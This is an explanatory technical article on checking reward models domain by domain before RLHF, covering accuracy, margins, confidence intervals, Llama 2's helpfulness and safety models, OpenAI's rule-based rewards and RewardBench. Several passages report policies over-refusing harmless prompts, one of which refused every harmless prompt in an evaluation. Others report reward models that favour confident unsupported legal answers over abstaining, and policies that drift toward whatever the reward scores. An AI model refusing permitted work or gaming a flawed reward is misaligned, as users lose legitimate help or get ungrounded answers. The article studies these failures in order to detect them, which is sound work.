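# Checking a reward model domain by domain before training on it: accuracy, margin and hidden safety failures

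## How accuracy and margin are measured for each domain

A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a proxy for human judgement of the answer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to raise its scores. Researchers call the language model in this last step the policy and the process of adjusting it policy optimisation. Proximal policy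 optimisation (PPO) is a widely used algorithm for this.

Policy optimisation raises the reward model's score, whatever that score tracks. If a reward model gives high scores to correct maths solutions and also to confident legal answers with no basis, training will tend to produce more of both. Developers therefore test a reward model before they train on it, using answers whose ranking they already know. The headline result is usually a single average over tasks as different as algebra, poetry and requests for weapons instructions. Checking domain by domain means grouping the test prompts by kind and measuring, within each group, how often the reward model ranks the better answer first (accuracy) and by how much (margin).

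### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Reward models are trained and tested on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, a better answer (called "chosen") and a worse answer (called "rejected"). A human annotator, another language model or a fixed rule, such as agreement with a known solution, determines which answer is better.

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write each strength as the exponential of an unbounded score r, and the chance becomes

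P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of zero between the scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Lambert points out that only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any probability.

Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimising the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all training pairs. A pair with a score gap of +3 has a loss of about 0.05, a tie has 0.69, and a gap of −3 has 3.05, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on its parameters. Meta's Llama 2 team also added a required margin to the loss. Because the loss is an average over all pairs, a domain that supplies 2% of them contributes only 2% of the terms, and the loss can fall steadily while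 the model gets worse at ranking that domain's pairs.

Testing reuses the gap. The margin of a pair is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, so it is negative when the ranking is wrong. Within a domain of n pairs,

accuracy = (number of pairs with a margin above zero) / n

mean margin = (sum of the n margins) / n.

Random guessing gets 50% accuracy when each item is a pair of answers. Some tests instead compare one chosen answer with three rejected ones and count the item as correct only if the chosen answer scores highest, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%.

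Training software may not break accuracy or margin down by domain. The documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, defines the accuracy in its training log as the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, averaged over the latest logging interval. This gives a single number for all the prompts in that interval, whatever their domains. A developer who wants a figure for each domain has to label the prompts by domain and evaluate each group separately.

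### Sorting prompts into domains

A prompt can get its domain label from the dataset it came from, from an automatic classifier, or from a person who reads it. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used all three methods in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains. They labeled the safety prompts by source, since these came from an existing collection about when a model should and should not comply. They ran a quality annotator and a topic classifier on prompts from real conversations, then inspected the results by hand. They wrote the prompts for one small domain themselves, using questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

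Each way of labelling domains has drawbacks. A source label reflects whatever the collectors counted as safety. A classifier has to assign a question about a lethal dose of a common painkiller to one domain, though medicine and safety are both defensible. Hand labelling is slow, so hand-labelled domains tend to be small. Domain scores are still usable, but their meaning depends on how the domain was defined, and two benchmarks with a "safety" score may be testing different behaviour.

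There are two ways to combine results across domains into a single score. A pooled average runs over all test items, so larger domains count for more, while a domain average takes the mean of the domain scores, so every domain counts equally. Malik and colleagues chose the domain average. Their domains range from 102 to 495 prompts, so this choice changes how much each one counts. The 160 prompts on following precise instructions carry 16.7% of the weight in the domain average but would carry 8.6% in a pooled average. Neither weighting has much to do with how often the policy's eventual users will make each kind of request. A developer who worries about failures can also look at the worst-domain score, which is the lowest of the domain scores.

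### A worked example from legal question answering

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, studied systems that retrieve legal passages and answer questions from them. Such a system should answer when the passages contain the evidence and abstain when they do not. The team started from 100 expert-written questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, each with the passage that supports its answer. In half of the test conditions, they placed that passage among nine distractors. In the other half, they removed it and every other passage on the same topic, and supplied ten distractors.

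Four language models answered every question in every condition. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each response as an attempt or an abstention, and graded the attempts for faithfulness to the passages, correctness and completeness. Where the evidence was present, the team compared pairs of responses label by label in that order. The first label on which the responses differed determined both which was better and which category the pair joined. Where the evidence was missing, the team preferred an abstention to an attempt and considered nothing else. The domains therefore depend on the kind of mistake in the worse response and on what the passages contained, not on the prompt's topic.

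In the original data, an abstention on a question without evidence averaged 12 tokens (word fragments) and the competing attempt averaged 104, so the two could be told apart by length alone. For the revised test set, the team had a language model rewrite the short responses at greater length. In the missing-evidence category, "refusal_unanswerable", the better answer is now a refusal of two or three sentences. In "refusal_answerable", the worse answer is now a confident reply from general knowledge that ignores the passages, rather than a refusal as the category name suggests.

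The reward model in the example is Ministral-8B, an open-weight language model from the French company Mistral. It scores an answer by the average log-probability it assigns to each token, without a separate scoring layer. Franzone and colleagues report 59.3% accuracy for Ministral-8B without further training, and 65.4% for one run after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model directly on preference pairs, here 1,600 general pairs and 940 legal pairs with the original short refusals. Both accuracy figures cover the 280 pairs in the validation and test portions. A published file of per-category results doesn't name the models in its rows, but its first two totals match these two models' accuracies and confidence intervals to the last reported digit. The file splits those totals by category as follows.

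| Category | Pairs | Correct before DPO | Mean margin before DPO | Correct after DPO | Mean margin after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence present (refusal_answerable) | 159 | 113 (71.1%) | 0.197 | 132 (83.0%) | 0.642 |
| Evidence missing (refusal_unanswerable) | 83 | 28 (33.7%) | −0.143 | 27 (32.5%) | −0.234 |
| Faithfulness | 24 | 17 (70.8%) | 0.177 | 14 (58.3%) | 0.059 |
| Correctness | 7 | 3 (42.9%) | 0.037 | 3 (42.9%) | −0.062 |
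| Completeness | 7 | 5 (71.4%) | 0.226 | 7 (100%) | 1.857 |
| Pooled average | 280 | 166 (59.3%) | 0.091 | 183 (65.4%) | 0.345 |
| Domain average | | 58.0% | 0.099 | 63.3% | 0.452 |

The categories add up to 113 + 28 + 17 + 3 + 5 = 166 correct pairs out of 280. Before DPO the two averages are close, at 59.3% and 58.0%, and both suggest a mediocre reward model that does slightly better than chance. On the missing-evidence pairs, Ministral-8B does much worse than chance, scoring the unsupported legal answer higher than the refusal in two out of three of them.

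DPO raised the total number of correctly ranked pairs by 17. The evidence-present category gained 19 and completeness gained 2, while faithfulness lost 3 and the missing-evidence category lost 1. The mean margin for missing evidence also fell further below zero, from −0.143 to −0.234. A developer who compared only the totals would choose the model after DPO, even though it is no better at recognising when to abstain and, in the missing-evidence category, favours the wrong answer by a wider gap on average.

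The domain average does not help here either. It rose by 5.4 points, but the two extra completeness pairs alone added 5.7 points, because each pair in that category of seven moves the category's score by 14 points. Of the summary figures, only the worst-domain score moved in the right direction, falling from 33.7% to 32.5%.

Franzone and colleagues reduced this weakness by training on legal pairs with the lengthened refusals, along with the general pairs. Overall accuracy reached 84.9%, averaged over three runs, and the missing-evidence category rose to between 67 and 69 correct out of 83. They attribute the improvement to length, because the original pairs taught the model as much about short and long answers as about evidence. Part of the gain may come from the reward model recognising a writing style, since the same language model, working from the same instructions, rewrote both the training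 and the test responses.

### Why raw margins do not compare across models

The table's margins generally can't be compared with those of another reward model. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten leaves every ranking, and therefore accuracy, unchanged, but makes every margin ten times larger. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) argues formally that the training objective fixes the scale of the scores, which is otherwise arbitrary, and that a mean margin is informative about one model's confidence but not comparable across models.

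The legal results show how much the scales can differ. The column containing the 0.091 above ranges from about −180 to over 1,800 across the whole file. The scoring rule probably explains part of this range. Franzone and colleagues average log-probabilities over tokens on the legal test but sum them on ContextualJudgeBench, a general-purpose test, and for specialist reward models they use the scoring layer's raw output. Summed scores depend heavily on length. If a model assigns an average log-probability of −1 to each token, a 12-token refusal scores −12 and a 104-token answer scores −104, a gap of 92 due entirely to length.

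One way to compare margins across reward models is to divide each margin by the standard deviation of all the scores that model gives on the test set. A margin of 2 from a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 4 becomes 0.5, while a margin of 0.3 from a model with a standard deviation of 0.2 becomes 1.5, so the second margin is wider. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) instead rescales each model's scores so that its lowest score over the dataset becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This is simple, but one outlier can compress all the other scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) normalises over all the responses to each prompt, which makes prompts comparable but erases any difference between a domain where the scores spread widely and one where they barely move. For a domain-by-domain check, a single divisor for the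 whole model is safer because it preserves the proportions between domains.

The other remedy is to pass each margin through the logistic function. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, this gives the probability the model assigns to the chosen answer being the better one. A margin of −0.143 becomes 46%, and a margin of 3 becomes 95%. The conversion also limits the effect of outliers, since margins of 10 and 1,000 both become practically 100%. It should be applied to each pair before averaging, because the logistic of an average is not the average of the logistics. Scale can still be a problem, because a model with inflated scores will produce overconfident probabilities near 0% and 100%, which can be detected only by comparing them with the actual accuracy. For a score like Ministral-8B's, an average log-probability that was not fitted as a Bradley-Terry score in that form, the 46% is only a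 convenient rescaling.

### Small domains, paired tests and false alarms

Splitting a test into domains makes every figure noisier. Franzone and colleagues attach a Wilson interval to each accuracy, which for an accuracy p on n pairs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, has

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n).

For 28 correct out of 83, the Wilson interval runs from 24.5% to 44.4%, entirely below 50%, so chance is a poor explanation for the missing-evidence result. For the correctness category, with 3 out of 7, it runs from 15.8% to 75.0%, which is compatible with almost any view of the reward model. Even 7 out of 7 in completeness after DPO has a lower limit of 64.6%. The simpler textbook interval would have zero width there, which is why Wilson's is preferable for small groups. An accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points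 either way with 100 pairs and about five with 400. Margins have no such formula, so the usual method is the bootstrap, which randomly draws the original number of pairs from the domain with replacement and computes their mean margin. This is repeated 10,000 times, and the reported range is the one that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Both methods treat the pairs as independent, but often they are not. Franzone and colleagues split their 100 questions 80/10/10, so all 280 pairs in the table come from twenty questions, and one unusual question can affect about a dozen pairs. The interval then understates the uncertainty. A better bootstrap would resample whole questions instead of single pairs.

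Measured accuracy also depends on how reliable the labels are, which varies by domain. Three additional language models re-labelled the legal responses. The four judges agreed 99.9% of the time on whether a response was an attempt or an abstention, but only 84.3% of the time on whether it was faithful. Corrected for chance, their agreement on faithfulness was only 0.379, where 1 is perfect. Few people would therefore dispute the labels behind the missing-evidence failure, but a faithfulness accuracy of 71% may partly reflect disputable labels. No legal expert checked the responses directly.

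Two reward models should be compared on the same items, with a test that uses the item-by-item results. McNemar's test counts only the pairs that exactly one model gets right and calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be if each were a coin flip. In the evidence-present category, the model got 113 pairs right before DPO and 132 after. The Wilson intervals, 63.6% to 77.6% and 76.4% to 88.1%, overlap slightly, but that does not mean accuracy was unchanged. The published counts do not show which pairs changed, but they limit the possibilities. In the least favourable case, 46 pairs went from wrong to right and 27 from right to wrong, and coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 3.5% of the time. In the most favourable case, all 19 changes were from wrong to right, and the probability is about four in a million. The gain is significant at the conventional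 5% level in either case, setting aside the twenty-question problem. In the missing-evidence category, the fall from 28 to 27 is indistinguishable from no change whichever pairs changed, so the proper conclusion is that DPO failed to improve that category.

Checking many domains also produces false alarms. Suppose a new reward model is exactly as good as the old one in every domain, and a developer flags any domain where a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With five independent domains, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, and with twenty it is 64%. Chance also lowers the worst-domain score. If five domains each have 50 pairs and a true accuracy of 75%, the lowest score will average about 68%, so some domain will nearly always look weak.

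The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of domains, so with five domains it drops from 5% to 1%. The missing-evidence category still meets this threshold, because guessing would produce 28 or fewer correct out of 83, or a result equally far above half, only about 0.4% of the time. But a strict threshold makes real failures in small domains easier to miss. A missed failure is trained into the policy, which is worse than having to collect another few hundred test pairs because of a false alarm. It seems more sensible to collect more pairs in any domain flagged at the uncorrected threshold, then apply the corrected threshold to the new pairs.

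### From the margin to the trained policy

So far the margin has been a description of the reward model. Its connection with the policy comes from the quantity that policy optimisation maximises. Developers do not normally maximise the reward alone, because a policy that is free to chase the score can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to the policy's own answers. For a given prompt, write p₀(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y, p(y) for the policy's, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is to maximise

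average of r(y) − β · log( p(y) / p₀(y) ), over answers y drawn from the policy.

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point.

Lambert derives the exact solution in a few lines. Divide the objective by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum of the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) − r(y)/β. Now define a new distribution q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of q, the expression to minimise is the KL divergence between p and q, minus log Z. The second term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy p₁ is therefore q itself:

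p₁(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The effect on a preference pair follows by dividing this equation for the chosen answer by the same equation for the rejected one. Z cancels, and what remains is

p₁(chosen) / p₁(rejected) = [ p₀(chosen) / p₀(rejected) ] · exp(margin/β).

Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the better answer against the worse one by exp(margin/β). A positive margin raises those odds, a negative margin lowers them, and a larger margin in either direction changes them more. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels, and scoring a whole domain high or low has no effect. Only the gaps between answers to the same prompt matter, which is why it is more useful to examine each domain's margins than its average score.

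Franzone and colleagues did not train a policy on their scores, but their margins illustrate what would happen if someone used the scores unchanged as the reward. With a margin of −0.143 and β = 0.05, the log-odds of the better answer shift by −2.86, which multiplies its odds by about 0.06. A starting model that abstains 60% of the time and otherwise invents an answer would abstain about 8% of the time at the optimum. The margin of −0.234 after DPO would multiply the odds by 0.009. In the evidence-present category, the margin of 0.197 multiplies the odds of the grounded answer by about 51, so the same training run would make the policy much better at using evidence but much worse at abstaining when there is none.

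The result is very sensitive to β. At β = 0.2, the margin of −0.143 halves the odds of the better answer. At 0.1 it cuts them to about a quarter of their original value, and at 0.01 to less than a millionth. β plays a corresponding role in DPO, and the legal team tried values over this whole range. Multiplying all scores and β by ten gives exactly the same policy, so a raw margin is meaningful for training only once β is fixed. A standard training run also uses one β for all domains, so lowering it to get more out of a small but correct margin in maths does more damage wherever the margin is negative.

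Accuracy alone cannot show any of this, because it depends only on the sign of each margin, not its size. If nine of ten pairs have a margin of +0.1 and the tenth has a margin of −2, accuracy is 90%. But at β = 0.1, a margin of +0.1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 2.7, while a margin of −2 divides them by almost 500 million. The mean margin of −0.11 does signal a problem here, but in other cases a few large positive margins can outweigh many small negative ones. In the correctness category before DPO, for example, only 3 of 7 pairs were ranked correctly, yet the mean margin was +0.037. exp(mean margin/β) is the geometric mean of the multipliers in a domain, and the multipliers for individual prompts may be far above or below it.

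The formula also describes an end point that real training may never reach, because developers stop early and algorithms such as PPO learn only from answers the policy generates. If the policy almost never produces anything like the two answers in a test pair, the margin between them has little influence on training. The speed of learning on a prompt depends on the reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread over the policy's own answers to that prompt.

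## Llama 2: separate reward models for helpfulness and safety

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of open-weight language models, along with a chat version trained with RLHF. In *Llama 2*, Touvron and colleagues (2023) explain that they used two reward models for the chat version, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals can conflict. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, are helpful to the person who asked for them but unsafe. A single reward model would have to tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones as well as rank the answers, and the team expected two separate models to have an easier task.

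Annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers from different versions of the chat model, and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons over 14 weekly batches, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and held out 1,000 from each batch for testing. Each reward model also trained on some of the other's data. The safety model's training data included 10% helpfulness data, which mainly improved its accuracy on pairs where both answers were safe.

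### Accuracy on both test sets

Touvron and colleagues tested both reward models on both test sets and split the results by how strongly annotators had preferred the better answer. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Reward model | Test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
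| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |

Each model did best on its own subject, but the helpfulness model was only 1.7 points behind on safety overall. The gap was wider on the safety pairs with the clearest preference, where the helpfulness model was wrong 10.1% of the time and the safety model 5.7%. Across six test sets, including public ones, the helpfulness model averaged 70.6% accuracy and the safety model 64.3%. A developer choosing a single reward model by that average would have picked the one that was worse on both safety sets.

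The totals also depend on the mix of pairs. As the chat model improved, annotators found its answers harder to tell apart, and the share of "negligibly better" ratings rose from batch to batch. An unchanged reward model would therefore have scored lower on later batches. The mix also explains the safety total of 64.5%. The safety model was right 94.3% of the time when the preferred answer was safe and the other was not, but these pairs made up only 18% of the safety data. In the other 82%, its accuracy was 56.9% when both answers were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe.

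### The margin term and its ablation

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ignores how strongly an annotator preferred an answer. Touvron and colleagues put that information back by subtracting a required margin m inside the logistic function:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

Llama 2 tried two scales for the margin m. The large scale set m to 3 for "significantly better" and to 2, 1 and 0 for the progressively weaker ratings. The small scale used 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With m = 3, a pair whose preferred response scores 3 points higher has a loss of 0.69, the same as a tied pair would have without the margin. The loss falls to about 0.05 when the gap reaches 6.

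Adding the margin term to the helpfulness model produced modest gains in accuracy. Accuracy on "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% without the term to 80.4% with the small margin and 80.7% with the large one. On "negligibly better" pairs, it was 54.5%, 55.0% and 54.3%, respectively. Overall accuracy was 62.5%, 63.0% and 62.9%. Even if the test set contained all 14,000 held-out pairs, each overall figure would be uncertain by about 0.8 points, so the overall gain is hard to distinguish from noise without a paired test.

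The margin term had a clearer effect on the scores, pushing them towards two extremes, more so at the larger setting. The team warned that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such a change. Doubling every margin between scores while keeping β fixed has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

### One reward from two scores

For policy optimisation the team had to turn two scores, each between 0 and 1, into one reward. They tagged the prompts that might elicit unsafe answers and applied this rule:

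reward = safety score, if the prompt is tagged or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise.

They then converted the result back to an unbounded scale and whitened it, which normally means rescaling to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Whitening cancels any overall stretching by the margin term, but not the split into two clusters. Finally, they subtracted the KL penalty.

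On the safety test set, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. On any untagged prompt, the rest would have received their helpfulness score as the reward. One example from the paper, an explanation of how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up, scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. That answer would earn a poor reward if the prompt were tagged, but nearly the highest possible reward if it were not.

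The absolute level of the safety score also matters because of the threshold. Adding a constant to every raw score changes no margin, but it can move answers across the threshold. Touvron and colleagues found that an extra loss term for recognising unsafe answers raised the safety model's accuracy only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but raised the share of unsafe answers scored below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%. A developer who uses a reward model as a filter therefore has to test it at the chosen threshold as well as on preference pairs.

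### What later developers did with the margin

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (January 2024) replaced the fixed values of m with an adaptive margin. They trained ten reward models on the same public dataset in different random orders, and set each pair's required margin to the average of the ten models' margins. When a user asked for a singer's home address, refusing scored 9.16 higher than answering. When a user asked for a running plan, two replies that asked nearly identical questions differed by 0.0027. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average margin, which suggests that many of their labels were wrong.

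The adaptive margin improved accuracy but did not stabilise policy optimisation. When Wang and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, the policy moved rapidly and erratically away from its starting point late in training, as it did with an ordinary reward model. Training was steady only when they also reversed or softened the suspect labels. GPT-4 judged the results, and by its ratings their methods clearly improved answers to harmful prompts and less clearly improved answers to ordinary requests.

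Meta dropped the margin term within a year. For Llama 3 it trained one reward model to cover different capabilities, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports diminishing improvements from the term as the data grew. Annotators still rated how strongly they preferred an answer, but the team used these ratings only to filter the data, keeping pairs rated "significantly better" or "better" and discarding closer ones. The team also favoured DPO over PPO, and used the reward model to select the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers for further training. Selecting the best answer depends only on the order of the scores, so wider margins mattered less.

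Other researchers multiply the loss by the strength of the preference instead of subtracting a margin. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a version with weights of 1, 3 and 10. Once a pair is well separated, multiplying the loss pushes the scores apart less than requiring a margin does. When the scores are already 3 apart, the ordinary loss has a gradient of 0.05. Multiplying by 3 raises it to 0.14, while requiring a margin of 3 raises it to 0.5. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead uses judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, and sets the margin required for the stronger preference to the margin of the weaker one.

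*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues that the fixed margins and weights are arbitrary because they aren't based on a model of how people assign ratings. It proposes learning the corresponding values from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method. None of these variants has become standard practice, according to Lambert, and most developers still record only which answer the rater preferred.

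### OpenAI's rule-based safety scores

More safety data made Llama 2's chat model better at refusing offensive requests, but also more likely to refuse harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about a dessert called "sex in a pan". OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) addressed this over-refusal. It started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, which included no unsafe requests, and added a second score based on written rules.

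The rules rest on simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental towards the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The safety score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, and the total reward is the helpfulness score plus the safety score. To set the weights, the team generated four answers of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts and minimised

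max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer),

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. The prompts included harmless ones close to the boundary, so the rules could penalise needless refusals too.

Mu and colleagues compared three policies. One was trained with the helpfulness reward alone, one with a reward model also trained on human safety comparisons, and one with the helpfulness reward plus the rules. Team members judged the answers without knowing which policy had produced them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the safety and non-refusal rates. The last column comes from an automatic test on 790 real user prompts that a classifier had flagged as unsafe.

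| Reward | Safe answers | Harmless prompts not refused | F1 | Safe answers to flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 69.3% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% | 99.8% |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 96.0% |

The rules produced slightly less safety than the human data but avoided most of the over-refusal. The helpfulness-only policy looks much safer in the first column than in the last. Judging by the standard errors, the first column pools all the prompts in the human evaluation, about four in five of which were harmless.

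Before training any policy, Mu and colleagues checked the helpfulness reward model on prompts that called for a refusal. It barely separated ideal refusals from poor ones, or from answers with forbidden content. Yet optimising a policy on this reward alone made the policy safer. For a medium-sized model, the share of safe answers rose from 71.1% to 84.9%, while the share of harmless prompts that it did not refuse fell from 97.3% to 95.6%. (The paper's table appears to have these two column headings swapped, since the figures as labelled would contradict its other results.) They hypothesise that helpfulness data rewards politeness, which may correlate with safety.

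This is evidence that a reward model trained without safety data need not make the policy less safe. The prompts used to train this policy also contained no unsafe requests, so the improvement must have carried over from ordinary conversations. Margins on safety pairs cannot predict this effect, because they describe the reward on prompts absent from the policy's training. Still, the larger helpfulness-only policy gave unsafe answers to almost a third of the flagged prompts.

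Adding safety data, on the other hand, caused a failure that a domain check could have caught. The first reward model with human safety data produced a policy that had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the harmless training prompts included a refusal as a bad example, so across the safety data, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones. Safety comparisons made up 1% of the reward model's data. The reward model scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as high as helpful answers, but the team discovered the problem only after running PPO. They then added refusals as bad examples and retrained the reward model. The figures in the table come from this corrected version.

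### A configurable safety reward

Meta's safety model and OpenAI's rules each had one safety policy built in. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that takes both a conversation and a set of plain-language safety rules as input. A developer can rewrite the rules without retraining the model. Its score is the log-odds of the word "safe" against "unsafe".

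They trained the model both to classify answers and to distinguish a strict from a lenient wording of the same rule. For the second task, they kept the conversation fixed and required a margin between the model's scores under the two wordings. They thus used Llama 2's margin term to separate two wordings of a rule instead of two answers.

On test pairs of this kind, the new model reached 78.2% accuracy on one dataset and 64.8% on another, against 65.1% and 59.8% for the best existing models in the comparison. On Safe-RLHF, a set of ordinary safety preferences, its accuracy was 76.3% against 64.2%. It also had the highest F1 on two over-refusal benchmarks, at 0.941 and 0.831.

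Jiang and colleagues then used REINFORCE++, a relative of PPO, to train policies for five settings with different safety rules. The reward was the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, so it favored answers that were both safe and helpful. The safety score came from either their own model or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they had built it from, and the table compares the results.

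| Setting | Safety, Llama 3.1 | Safety, configurable | Combined, Llama 3.1 | Combined, configurable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab publisher | 0.916 | 0.766 | 3.475 | 3.603 |
| Film production | 0.866 | 0.810 | 3.113 | 3.981 |
| Game development | 0.869 | 0.797 | 3.096 | 3.710 |
| Language learning | 0.931 | 0.825 | 2.831 | 3.884 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.941 | 0.850 | 3.900 | 4.168 |

The configurable reward led to a higher combined score than the Llama 3.1 reward in every setting, but a lower safety score. Its advantage came from helpfulness, which averaged 4.80 against 3.61. Jiang and colleagues suggest, for the Arab publisher, that the Llama 3.1 reward made the policy too cautious. That would explain the Llama 3.1 policy's lower helpfulness, but it would explain the configurable policy's lower safety score only if some of the additional answers broke the rules. With reward distillation,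 which fits the policy to the reward gaps between pairs of answers, the configurable model again had the best combined score in every setting. Its safety score was higher than the Llama 3.1 policy's in two settings, equal in one, and only 0.005 lower in the other two.

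## RewardBench and RM-Bench: what a single safety or maths score concealed

Meta and OpenAI tested their reward models on comparisons they had collected themselves, so outsiders had no common test for reward models from different developers. On 20 March 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, released RewardBench, a public benchmark. In the launch post, *RewardBench* (2024), Ai2 called it the first benchmark for reward models and gave results for more than 30 of them. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) extended the list to more than 80.

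Before RewardBench, developers mostly measured how well a reward model agreed with older collections of human preferences. Annotators disagree so often in those collections that accuracy tops out at 60% to 70%. RewardBench mainly uses pairs with a checkable reason for the ranking, such as a bug in one of two programs. A good reward model should get nearly all of these right, so a low score in one domain is less likely to be the result of doubtful labels.

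### How five sections become one score

The Chat section (358 pairs) covers ordinary conversation, and Chat Hard (456) contains trick questions and polished answers to a slightly different request. Safety (740) mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that it should answer. Reasoning (1,431) has 447 maths pairs and 984 coding pairs. Prior Sets has about 17,200 pairs from four older preference datasets. Lambert and colleagues combine the accuracies as follows:

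score = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior Sets) / 4.5.

RewardBench's overall score is an average of its domain scores, in which Prior Sets gets half the weight of each other domain, partly because its labels are noisy. Prior Sets therefore accounts for 11% of the score, whereas it would account for 85% if all pairs were pooled and weighted equally. Within Reasoning, RewardBench gives each maths pair extra weight so that maths and code count equally.

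Reward models with different safety and reasoning accuracies can get the same overall score. Three models on the 2024 RewardBench leaderboard all scored 73.4. On safety and reasoning respectively, zephyr-7b-alpha scored 74.3% and 75.1%, tulu-2-dpo-13b 78.2% and 73.2%, and Matter-0.1-7B-boost 66.3% and 83.9%.

A total score can also hide a regression between two versions of a model. According to Lambert and colleagues, zephyr-7b-alpha and zephyr-7b-beta differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data. From alpha to beta, the total fell from 73.4 to 71.8, while safety fell from 74.3% to 61.0%. Gains of 3.7 points in Chat and 2.8 in Reasoning offset much of the loss. The researchers link the safety gap to the removal of refusals from the training data.

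All three models with the 73.4 total are chat models trained with DPO, which can also serve as reward models. The reward for an answer is the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the model before DPO. When Lambert and colleagues used the trained model's probabilities alone, tulu-2-dpo-13b lost 36.5 points in safety and gained 2.2 in reasoning. A developer who changes only the scoring rule therefore has reason to repeat the check in every domain.

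### Refusing too much and refusing too little

Four of the five safety subsets contain requests that a model should refuse. The fifth contains harmless prompts with alarming words, from a test called XSTest. Inspect Evals' *XSTest* describes a full set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. RewardBench uses all the safe prompts and 154 of the unsafe ones.

Lambert and colleagues found that some reward models ranked both kinds of pair well, some tended to score refusals higher whatever the request, and some tended to do the same for compliant answers. The table gives accuracies in per cent for eight reward models. The last column shows the safety score recalculated to correct an error in the subset weights.

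| Pattern | Reward model | Dangerous requests | Offensive requests | XSTest, unsafe | Do-Not-Answer | XSTest, harmless | Safety score, published | Safety score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 79.4 | 87.2 | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Balanced | Starling-RM-34B | 84.0 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 61.8 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 87.7 |
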